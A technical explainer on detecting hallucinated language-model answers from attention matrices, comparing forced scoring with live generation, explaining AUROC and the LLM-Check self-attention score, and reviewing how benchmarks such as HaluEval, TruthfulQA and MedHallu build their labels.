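# Detecting hallucinated answers from a language model's attention matrices under forced scoring

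## Attention matrices and the scoring of labelled answers

Large language models produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is false or unsupported by the documents a user supplied. Researchers call this hallucination. One way to catch it is to check the output against an encyclopaedia or a search engine, which requires a source that covers the question. Another is to have the model answer the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Both methods take extra time. Looking inside the model while it processes a single answer is faster, where it works.

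A language model's attention matrices record how much the processing of each piece of text draws on earlier pieces. Since 2024, researchers have used these matrices to compute scores meant to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) distinguish attention that is too concentrated from attention that is too diffuse, and look for both in answers already labelled true or false. Such scores often differ between true and false answers, but it is harder to establish that the falsehood causes the difference, because the false answers may also be longer or come from a different writer.

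### From tokens to rows of attention

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The main parts of a transformer layer are a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head produces its own attention matrix. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for detailed measurements, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one pass over a text produces 144 matrices.

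A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of query i and key j (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. Call the outcome sᵢⱼ. A function named softmax then converts the scores of one token into shares:

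Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

Suppose the second token has a score of 2.2 for the first token and 0 for itself. Since exp(2.2) is about 9 and exp(0) is 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. These shares form row 2 of the attention matrix.

The sum in the formula stops at token i because of the causal mask. A model that writes from left to right must not use later tokens, so the mask replaces their scores with minus infinity, which softmax turns into zeros, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes. Every row of the matrix therefore sums to 1, and every entry above the diagonal is zero. The first row is a 1 followed by zeros, since the first token can attend only to itself. Some models, such as BERT, do not write text from left to right and have no causal mask.

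The attention matrix shows which tokens a head takes information from, but not what that information is, because the matrix leaves out the value vectors. The head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors of tokens 1 to i, each multiplied by its token's share of the attention. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that a token with a large share and a very short value vector has little influence on this sum. For example, a share of 0.85 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.085, while a share of 0.05 on a value vector of length 10 contributes one of length 0.5.

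The attention matrix also doesn't show whether anything is true. A head can put heavy weight on the right sentence of a document while the model writes the wrong date, and it can put just as much weight on a false sentence. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the value vectors can cause hallucinations without abnormal attention. They also cite evidence that the network's feed-forward layers store factual associations. If a model fails to retrieve a fact from those layers, its attention may look normal.

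### Three small matrices

The table gives three causal attention matrices, row by row, for sequences of four tokens, which are long enough to show the patterns that matter for detection. The matrices are idealised examples and do not come from a real model.

| Row | Uniform | First-token | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
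| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

The uniform matrix is the extreme case of diffuse attention. All the scores in a row are equal, so every visible token gets the same share. In the first-token matrix, nearly all the attention goes to token 1. This pattern is common in real models, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. In the window matrix, each token attends equally to itself and the token before it. Softmax alone never returns an exact zero, so the zeros in the lower left of this matrix must come from an additional mask or rounding.

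Attention is concentrated in both matrices, on one fixed position in the first-token matrix and on each row's nearest neighbours in the window matrix. With first-token attention, information from token 1 can reach token 4 in a single layer, while tokens 2 and 3 contribute a share of only 0.05 each. With window attention, token 4 gets nothing directly from token 1, whose content moves one position per layer and needs three layers to arrive.

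Column totals measure how much attention each token receives. Each matrix distributes 4 units of attention, one per row. Token 1 receives 3.65 of them in the first-token matrix and 1.5 in the window matrix. In the uniform matrix it receives 2.08, more than half, although no row gives it more attention than any other visible token. This is because every later token can attend to token 1, whereas only token 4 can attend to token 4. A large column total therefore does not prove that attention is concentrated, and a report that hallucinated answers show "concentrated" attention means little unless we know which positions receive it.

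### Unsupported answers and false answers

The word "hallucination" covers at least two faults. An answer can be unfaithful to its source text, or it can be wrong about the world. Suppose a prompt contains a museum's leaflet that gives 1987 as the year of opening. An answer is unfaithful if it contradicts the leaflet by giving 1978, or if it adds that entry is free on Sundays, which the leaflet does not mention. An answer can have one fault without the other. If the leaflet has a misprint, the answer "1987" is faithful but false, and entry on Sundays may really be free even though the leaflet does not say so.

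When the prompt contains a source text, one can measure how much attention goes to the tokens that should support the answer. A bare question, such as who wrote a particular novel, contains no such tokens, so the knowledge has to come from the model's trained parameters.

Published definitions do not always separate the two faults. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines hallucination as content that conflicts with the source or cannot be verified against factual knowledge, which covers both. The categories also overlap in *HalluLens* (2025), which places the factual errors of a later benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, partly under "extrinsic hallucination", a common name for content that the input neither supports nor contradicts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses a stricter standard that concerns only literal truth about the real world. By this standard, a claim that holds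 only within a belief system, such as astrology, is false, and "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

### Forced scoring and live generation

To test a detector, one needs answers, labels, and the attention matrices that go with them.

In forced scoring, also called teacher forcing, a researcher appends an existing answer to a prompt, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads its attention without generating new text. The model that processes the text (the reader model) does not have to be the model or person that wrote the answer (the writer model).

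In live generation, the model writes the answer itself, and the researcher records its attention matrices as it writes. Afterwards, a human labels the answer, or another model does so by comparing it with a reference.

Dahlem and colleagues used forced scoring on the true and false answers that come with benchmarks. Binkowski and colleagues used live generation, scoring their own models' answers to benchmark questions. A language model judged those answers, and some of the labels were reviewed manually. Both groups report results on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, but their results on the same benchmark may concern entirely different texts.

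### Scores, probes and AUROC

Some detectors are formulas that compute a number from an answer's attention matrices, with no training on labelled examples. Others use a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples how to combine many internal measurements. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

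Binkowski and colleagues compare two uses of the same measurement. AttentionScore averages it over all the heads of a layer and combines the layers, while AttnLogDet gives the values for individual heads to a probe. In GPT-2, a plain average would give each of the 144 heads a weight of 1/144, whereas a probe can give one head a large positive weight, another a negative one, and most of the rest almost none. This helps if only a few heads are informative, but the probe will also use any other difference between the two groups of answers in its training data, including length. Researchers therefore test a probe on answers left out of its training data. Binkowski and colleagues split their data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four.

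The standard measure for both kinds of detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. For example, if a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, because only the order of the scores matters. Someone who wants to flag answers in practice still has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms that come with it.

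In this example a high score indicates hallucination. If a low score did so instead, the same ranking would have an AUROC of only 1/6. A score's polarity is the end of its scale that indicates hallucination, and for attention scores it is often unknown in advance. Dahlem and colleagues therefore report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, using the labels to choose. Their figures cannot fall below 0.5, and they measure how well a score performs when its polarity is known, which is better than a user without labels could do. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that determining the polarity for real use would take 50 to 100 labelled examples.

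Taking the better of the two directions also raises the average result for random scores. With two hallucinated and three correct answers, that average is 0.73. It falls to about 0.52 with 300 independent answers of each kind.

### HaluEval, TruthfulQA and MedHallu

Three benchmarks supply the labelled answers for the study by Dahlem and colleagues, and their true and false answers have very different origins.

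HaluEval contains 35,000 samples. Li and colleagues built 30,000 of them from existing data sets, divided equally among question answering, dialogue and summarisation. The question-answering part uses HotpotQA, a set of questions and short answers that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant passage, and told it to write a plausible but incorrect answer at most about five words longer than the right one. In the prompt's example, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two such answers under two styles of instruction and then selected the more plausible one.

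Human labellers worked only on the remaining 5,000 samples, which are ChatGPT's replies to general requests. Three people judged each reply, and the majority found hallucination in 977 of them (19.5%). In the other 30,000 samples, an answer is labelled hallucinated because ChatGPT was told to hallucinate, which does not guarantee that the answer is false. For example, one of the four patterns offered for question answering is an answer that is too general or too specific, and such an answer can be true. Dahlem and colleagues used 10,000 HaluEval items whose answers had a median length of seven tokens, which suggests the items came from the question-answering part.

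TruthfulQA is much smaller, with 817 questions in 38 categories, and provides no source text for the model to read. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to draw out popular misconceptions. They tested 437 of them on GPT-3, discarding any that it consistently got right, and wrote the other 380 without that filter. They compiled the true reference answers from Wikipedia or another cited source, and for the false ones they also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. For the question of where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers include that he was cremated, and the false ones include that his body was frozen. An outside validator who saw 100 of the questions, each with one true and one false answer, disagreed with the labels on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the validator's mistakes.

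The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is a form of forced scoring. The model generates no text, and the test computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer. The detectors discussed here use attention at this step instead of probabilities.

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 medical questions with true answers from an older data set and had the model Qwen2.5-14B write a false answer to each. They gave Qwen the true answer and the relevant research abstract, and required the false answer to be within 10% of the true answer's length. Three other models then compared the two answers without the abstract. A false answer passed if at least one model picked it as the true one, and counted as "hard" if all three did. A further automatic check removed false answers that only rephrased the true one. When repeated attempts failed, Pandit and colleagues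 kept the candidate most similar to the true answer.

The true answers come from *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), a collection of medical papers whose titles were questions or could easily become questions. Each true answer is the conclusion of a paper's abstract, in the scientists' own words, so "true" here means that one study concluded it. For 1,000 of these questions, two annotators with medical training also recorded whether the conclusion amounts to yes, no or maybe. Dahlem and colleagues used this subset of MedHallu and call it expert-labelled, but the experts' labels date from 2019, before the false answers existed, and concern the original papers.

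In MedHallu and the question-answering part of HaluEval, people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones, so a detector that only recognised machine-written text would do well on both. TruthfulQA has less of this problem because the same three researchers compiled both its true and false answers.

MedHallu and TruthfulQA also label answers by different rules. About 76% of the false answers in MedHallu belong to a category that Pandit and colleagues call misinterpretation of the question. In their example, the question is whether high doses of vitamin C help patients with sepsis, and the "hallucinated" answer says that vitamin C is water-soluble and useful for the immune system. That answer is true but irrelevant, and TruthfulQA's rules would count it as truthful.

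## Forced scoring and live generation compared

Suppose a model writes an answer of 20 tokens while a researcher records its attention matrices. If the researcher then appends the finished answer to the same prompt and runs the same model once over the whole text, the second run produces the same matrices, apart from rounding differences. A detector can still perform very differently under forced scoring and live generation because researchers usually apply the two methods to different texts.

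### Why the attention rows agree

The causal mask guarantees that forced scoring produces the same attention matrices as live generation. In the first layer, row i of a head's attention matrix depends only on tokens 1 to i, and so does the layer's output for token i. The second layer takes these outputs as its input, so the same is true there and in every later layer. No token after i can affect row i, whether that token is masked or has not been generated yet. Text-generation software relies on this when it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every step. Random sampling does not break the match, because it only affects which token comes next, and the researcher appends the tokens that the model actually drew.

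CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues note in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) that one can rebuild a model's internal states from the prompt and answer alone. The forced-scoring run has to use exactly the same tokens as the original generation, including any hidden instructions around the user's question. A tokenizer may split the text differently at the border between prompt and answer when the two are joined, so Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski tokenise them separately in *Grounding Probes* (2026). Numerical precision also matters. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained a probe at one precision and used it at another, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. Their probe reads the model's internal vectors rather than its attention weights, but the model computes its attention from those vectors.

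In live generation, the model picks token i using its output at token i − 1, then processes the new token, which produces row i. If an answer contains a wrong date, the date's own row therefore shows how the model handles the date once it is in the text, while the model chose the date one row earlier. In forced scoring, someone else may have chosen the date.

### Whose answer the model reads

When a model processes its own answer, forced scoring is a convenient way to reproduce live generation, because a researcher can save the text, label it, and extract the attention matrices later.

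A model can also score an answer that another model wrote. Its attention then records how it processes the text, and may not resemble the attention of the model that wrote the answer. Using a substitute model is the only option when the original model's internals are not public, and *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) uses forced scoring in this way.

Finally, a model may read an answer that somebody fabricated or edited for a benchmark, as in the study by Dahlem and colleagues. No model made these errors while trying to answer correctly.

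Fabricated answers have practical advantages. Each answer comes with a label, so nobody has to judge whether a free-form reply was right. Processing a finished text in one pass also takes less compute than generating it token by token, and the same collection of answers can serve any number of reader models. Rathmayr and colleagues needed only 14 to 50 minutes per reader to process 15,090 labelled responses and train a probe on them. A benchmark can also supply a true and a false answer to the same question, whereas live generation produces such a pair only by chance.

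The drawback of forced scoring is that the supplied tokens may be ones the model would never generate. The museum leaflet gives 1987 as the year of opening, but suppose a benchmark supplies the answer "1978". A model that would have copied the date correctly must now process a token that conflicts with its own prediction, and its attention may change because of the conflict. If the model had generated "1978" itself, its own computation would have favoured that date, and there might have been no conflict to detect. A detector could therefore do well on supplied errors by detecting this conflict, but miss the errors the model generates itself. Researchers can check for this because the forced pass also gives the probability that the model assigned to each supplied token.

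### Paired answers and hard questions

When every question in a test appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, a score computed from the prompt alone can't distinguish the two. The prompt comes before the answer, so its attention rows are identical in both cases. For example, if three questions have prompt scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the hallucinated answers get those three scores and so do the correct ones. Among the nine pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three, lower in three and the same in three. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 4.5/9, or exactly 0.5. The result is the same for any number of questions and any prompt score, including the output of a trained probe, because both groups contain the same scores.

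In live generation, each question usually appears once, with whatever answer the model gave. If the model gets the first two questions right and the third wrong, the same three prompt scores have an AUROC of 1. The scores may only reflect that the third question was harder, for example because it contained an obscure name. This can be useful as a warning, since hard questions produce more errors, but such a score could not be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

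Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how much of a live-generation result the prompt can explain. Llama-3.2-3B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, and van Dijk labelled each answer by matching it against reference answers. A logistic regression then predicted the labels from how far each attention head's rows depart from uniform attention, averaged over a set of tokens. Its AUROC was 0.77 using only the prompt tokens, 0.87 using only the answer tokens, and 0.82 using both.

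Each head contributes one average over all the tokens, so the prompt tokens dilute the answer tokens. This is probably why the combined score is lower than the answer-only score. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, since van Dijk also reports 0.84 and 0.86 for answer tokens with the same model and data set. The prompt score is lower than all of these but still far above guessing.

The answer tokens attend to the prompt, so their rows also carry information about the difficulty of the question. The difference between 0.77 and 0.87 therefore can't be attributed to the answer itself. A cleaner test would collect several live answers to each question and compare right and wrong answers within the same question.

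The RAGTruth data set comes close to this design. It contains nearly 18,000 responses written from supplied source texts, with six language models each responding to every prompt, and human annotators marked the unsupported passages. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on the reader's internal vector at the last prompt token, its AUROC was only 0.52. This fits the argument, but the figure is lower than the design alone would predict. Hallucinations are about twice as common in RAGTruth's data-to-text task, which turns structured records into prose, as in its question-answering and summarisation tasks, so a probe that only recognised the task should reach about 0.68 on the full training set. The 5,000 responses in this test may have had a less varied mix of tasks.

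### Rows, columns and early warnings

Since later tokens cannot change row i, a statistic that uses only this row is final once the model has processed token i. A statistic of column i, which describes the attention that token i receives, keeps changing until the answer ends. This difference is not visible under forced scoring, because the whole answer is available from the start, but it matters if a detector is supposed to give a warning while the model is still writing.

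Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, use statistics of both kinds to find hallucinated passages. One of their column statistics is the average attention that token j receives in an answer of T tokens:

μⱼ = (j·Aⱼⱼ + (j+1)·Aⱼ₊₁,ⱼ + … + T·A_Tⱼ) / (T − j + 1)

The method multiplies each entry by its row number because later rows divide their attention among more tokens. In the window matrix, where every token splits its attention equally between itself and the token before it, token 3 gets 0.5 from itself, 0.5 from token 4 and nothing from token 5. Multiplying by row number turns these into 1.5, 2 and 0, so token 3's average is 1.5 when it first appears, 1.75 after token 4 and about 1.17 after token 5. The average keeps falling as the answer grows, although the token has not changed.

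Ogasa and Arase's row statistic is the entropy of a token's outgoing attention, which is the sum of −A·ln A over the entries of the token's row. Entropy is highest when attention is uniform, and they divide it by ln i, the largest possible value for row i. For token 3 in the window matrix, the result is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, however long the answer becomes.

An early warning would concern the newest tokens, whose column statistics are the least complete. When a token has just appeared, its column has a single entry, the token's attention to itself. A detector trained on the full columns of finished answers would receive inputs unlike any in its training data. One could wait for a few more tokens, which delays the warning, or train on answers cut off at different points, which gives the detector less information. Ogasa and Arase avoid the problem by working on finished text. Their classifier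 also uses the tokens on both sides of each token it labels.

A token's internal vectors are final for the same reason its attention row is. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors to intervene while the model is writing. The system scores each new token, and if any score exceeds a threshold, it stops the answer and replaces it with a reply such as "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B without this monitor attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but Obeso and colleagues found that reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

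### Sampled and edited hallucinations

CH-Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a probe trained on edited errors can find errors a model makes by itself. They used three tasks with a source text: summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a given sentence, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. Llama-2-13B generated the sampled answers. Three annotators marked the shortest passages that would have to change for an answer to be faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

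The edited examples started from human-written reference answers. For the news summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used an existing collection in which people had inserted errors into the summaries. For the other two tasks, they kept the answer and changed the source. For example, where a reply calls Elvis Presley one of the most famous musicians of the century, the altered source calls him one of the least well known. Both the faithful and the unfaithful answers in these two tasks are therefore human-written, so a probe cannot tell them apart merely by recognising machine-written text.

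When the source is edited, the faithful and unfaithful examples no longer share a prompt, so a prompt-only signal no longer has to score 0.5. In the restaurant task, some edits deleted attributes from the list, and a probe could in principle respond to the shorter list.

The probes take as input the output vectors of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, not the attention weights. Van Dijk lists one design, the "attention-pooling probe", among attention-based methods, but the attention is part of the probe, which learns how much weight to give each answer token's internal vector.

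The table reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged). Random guessing can reach a high F1 when hallucinations are common, so the last row shows the F1 from guessing at the most favourable rate.

| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
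| Sampled | Sampled | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited | Sampled | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Sampled | Edited | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random guessing | Sampled | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Probes trained and tested on edited examples did best on every task, but training on edited examples helped little on sampled answers. In the restaurant task, the F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.71, which is no better than guessing, and in the conversation task it was only 0.04 above guessing. Probes for the news summaries retained more of their performance, even though that task had the smaller edited training set.

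Transfer in the other direction varied by task. Probes trained on sampled conversations and restaurant descriptions found edited errors almost as well as probes trained on edited errors, but the probe for news summaries fell to 0.17. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the edited summaries followed different labelling instructions. They also cite earlier evidence that constructed errors differ in kind from the errors models make. Whatever the cause, an excellent result on edited answers did not predict the result on sampled ones.

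### Probes on text from other writers

Off-policy data is text that the reader model did not write. The edited examples are both off-policy and artificial. CH-Wang and colleagues separated the two properties on a small scale by having Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B read answers sampled from Llama-2-13B. New probes trained on these readers detected hallucinations about as well as the probes on the writer, with no statistically significant difference. However, the three models are closely related.

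Obeso and colleagues compared five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model wrote long answers to factual questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check names, dates, citations and similar details in them. They trained a probe for each model on its own answers and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. A probe for a Mistral model did about equally well whether its training answers came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on larger models detected errors better, but errors in text written by larger models were harder to detect.

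Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about reading a model's unaltered attention. The probes were trained together with small additions to the model's weights, so training changed the model as well as the probes. The labels were also noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found about 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged details.

Rathmayr and colleagues used four unmodified models as readers, none of which had written any of the text. On RAGTruth their probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. When they removed one of the six writers from the training data and tested on that writer's responses, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02. Part of the overall AUROC comes from differences between the writers. Hallucinations appeared in 9% of GPT-4's responses and 56% of those from a Mistral model, so a probe gains from recognising the writer's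 style. Within a single writer's responses, the best reader averaged 0.86. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on any writer's own internal states, so their study does not show what is lost by using another model's states instead.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) did make that comparison in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, and they included attention features. They tried to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in answers by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare targets and would be 0.024 for random guessing. A detector based on Ogasa and Arase's attention features scored 0.371 with SmolLM2's own attention and 0.407 with the attention of Gemma 2, which had not written the answers. With internal vectors instead of attention, switching to Gemma 2 raised the score more, from 0.362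 to 0.471.

Gemma 2 is the more capable model, which could explain its advantage. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore also had SmolLM2 read answers written by the larger Mistral-7B, using internal vectors only. SmolLM2's vectors gave better detection than Mistral-7B's own with three of five types of classifier and worse detection with the other two. The test answers contained only 57 hallucinated passages and each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment does not settle which model's vectors work better, but it makes a large advantage for the writer's own vectors unlikely in this task.

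Other results favour scoring answers with a model that did not write them. Ogasa and Arase computed their attention features with Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, whose responses came from other models. Their detector found hallucinated tokens with an F1 of 0.55 in the data-to-text task, against 0.50 for the same model fine-tuned to mark hallucinations directly. The fine-tuned model did better on question answering, with 0.60 against 0.56. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that was trained only on mathematical answers by GPT-4o-mini but also worked well on answers by Claude, Gemini and Qwen models.

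The negative results mostly involve artificial training or test data. According to *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (2024), SAPLMA, an early probe, worked well on its own data set but was weaker at detecting hallucinations during live generation. Sriramanan and colleagues describe that data set as short, simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion."

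The largest drop appears in *PARALLAX* by Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026). A probe on the internal vectors of Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.96 on answers supplied by HaluEval but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. *PARALLAX* calls the first condition "teacher-forced", but the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, which gives a probe clues that ordinary forced scoring would not. Live generation removed those clues and replaced fabricated errors with the model's own, so not all of the 0.34 drop can be attributed to forced scoring.

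Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that every method they tried on RAGTruth scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Rathmayr and colleagues obtained 0.88 to 0.89 on the same data set. The amount of training data is a likely reason for the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of their 500 responses, and their main probe had 49,164 input values per response. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and reduced the input to 512 values after finding that larger probes memorised the training set.

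## LLM-Check and the attention each token pays to itself

Sriramanan and colleagues designed LLM-Check to assess a single answer without labelled examples, even without access to the model that wrote it. It computes several scores from one forced-scoring pass. Its attention score depends only on each token's attention to itself, and later studies adopted this score as a baseline.

### From the determinant to the diagonal

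The score starts from the determinant of an attention matrix, a number that linear algebra assigns to any square table. It is a sum of products, some with a minus sign, and each product takes exactly one entry from every row and every column. In a causal attention matrix nearly all of these products are zero. The first row has only one nonzero entry, in column 1. The second row has nonzero entries in columns 1 and 2, but column 1 is already taken, so it must use column 2. The same reasoning applies to every later row, which leaves only the product of the diagonal entries:

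det A = A₁₁ · A₂₂ · … · Aₘₘ

LLM-Check takes the logarithm and divides by the number of tokens, m:

score = (ln A₁₁ + ln A₂₂ + … + ln Aₘₘ) / m

Aᵢᵢ is the share of token i's attention that goes to itself, and the score is the average logarithm of this share over all tokens in the prompt and the answer. LLM-Check then averages the result over the heads of one layer. Sriramanan and colleagues call the method eigenvalue analysis because the diagonal entries of a triangular matrix are its eigenvalues. One can therefore read the eigenvalues off the diagonal, without the heavy computation they normally require.

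For the three four-token matrices introduced earlier, the scores are:

| Matrix | Diagonal | Determinant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.0417 | −0.79 |
| First-token | 1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.00025 | −2.07 |
| Window | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.52 |

The uniform matrix, the most diffuse of the three, gets the middle score. Attending to a distant first token moves weight off the diagonal, while attending to the nearest tokens, including the token itself, moves weight onto it. We therefore cannot infer from a high or low score whether attention is concentrated.

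The score also depends only on the diagonal. Suppose we keep the diagonal of the uniform matrix but move the rest of each row's attention to token 1, so that row 4 becomes 3/4, 0, 0, 1/4. The score is still −0.79, although token 4 no longer attends to tokens 2 and 3. A head could attend to a relevant sentence in a document or to an irrelevant one, and the score would be the same as long as each token's attention to itself did not change. A token's attention to itself also tends to shrink as a text gets longer, and dividing by the number of tokens does not correct for this.

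### Which direction indicates a hallucination

In a worked example, Llama-2-7B reads reference texts about a television programme, followed by a true or a false article about it. The true article calls the programme "The Ballad of Big Al" and the false one calls it "The Song of Big Al". At one intermediate layer, the log self-attention of the title's tokens averages −5.85 in the true article and −5.42 in the false one, which corresponds to typical self-attention of about 0.3% and 0.4% of a token's total attention. The first word, "The", has the same value in both because the causal mask blocks attention to later words, where the titles differ. The false article also averages higher where it names the wrong broadcaster and the wrong dinosaur, so a high score indicates hallucination in this example.

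Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that a model reacts to false statements because it has learned many true ones, but this does not explain why self-attention should rise. The tokens of the true title may attend to the same title in the references, which leaves less attention for themselves, while the false title has no such match. If this is right, the polarity might be different for a bare question with no source text.

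Later papers describe the opposite pattern. Binkowski and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on attention sinks, write that LLM-Check found lower values for hallucinated text. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, also treat a token's weak attention to itself as a sign of hallucination.

### The original experiments

The main test used 334 answers to general requests from a collection called FAVA, in which people had marked the errors. Half of the answers contained at least one error, and the prompts contained no source text. Running the answers through three models gave attention scores with an AUROC of 0.72 for both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers, the score detected only 15% to 25% of the hallucinated ones.

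LLM-Check's other scores did worse on these answers. The hidden score measures how varied the tokens' internal vectors are, also using a log-determinant. The output scores use the model's predicted probabilities. Perplexity is high when the answer's tokens have low probability, and entropy is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens.

The table gives AUROC with Llama-2-7B as the reader. The RAGTruth answers are summaries of news articles.

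| Answers | Source text | Attention score | Hidden score | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, errors marked by people | No | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.53–0.57 |
| FAVA, errors inserted by ChatGPT | Yes | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.74–0.77 |
| RAGTruth, written by Llama-2-7B | Yes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52–0.54 |
| RAGTruth, written by four other models | Yes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52–0.55 |

The output scores did far better on inserted errors than on any others, probably because inserted errors conflict with the reading model's own predictions. That conflict is likely stronger when the references in the prompt contain the correct wording. The attention score depended less on whether the FAVA errors were inserted, but it fell sharply on RAGTruth.

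Llama-2-7B's summaries are the only answers in the table that we know the reader wrote, so this row is the closest to live generation, and it is also the attention score's worst result. For the other models' summaries, AUROC ranged from 0.55 for Mistral-7B to 0.64 for GPT-4. The reported percentages imply that the GPT-4 figure is based on only 27 hallucinated and 27 correct summaries.

Sriramanan and colleagues also scored 1,908 single sentences from biographies written by GPT-3. They reported an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.80 for the attention score. Guessing would give about 0.73, since 73% of the sentences contained hallucinations.

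The speed advantage is much clearer. Computing the attention score for all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per answer on one graphics card. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other sampled answers, took 76 seconds, and INSIDE, which compares the internal vectors of several answers, took 98. Both were also less accurate on the main FAVA test, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.59, but the comparison may be unfair because the extra answers came from GPT-3 while Llama-2-7B did the checking. SelfCheckGPT had performed much better in its original tests, where similar GPT-3 models both generated the answers and checked them.

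### Choosing a layer

The attention and hidden scores in these experiments come from whichever layer gave the best result. This matters more for the attention score, which varied strongly from layer to layer. If 32 unrelated scores were pure noise, the best of them would average an AUROC of about 0.57 on a balanced set of 334 answers. Layers of the same model are related, so choosing the best one should inflate the result by less. This inflation therefore cannot explain the 0.72 on FAVA, but it could explain the 0.54 on Llama-2-7B's own summaries.

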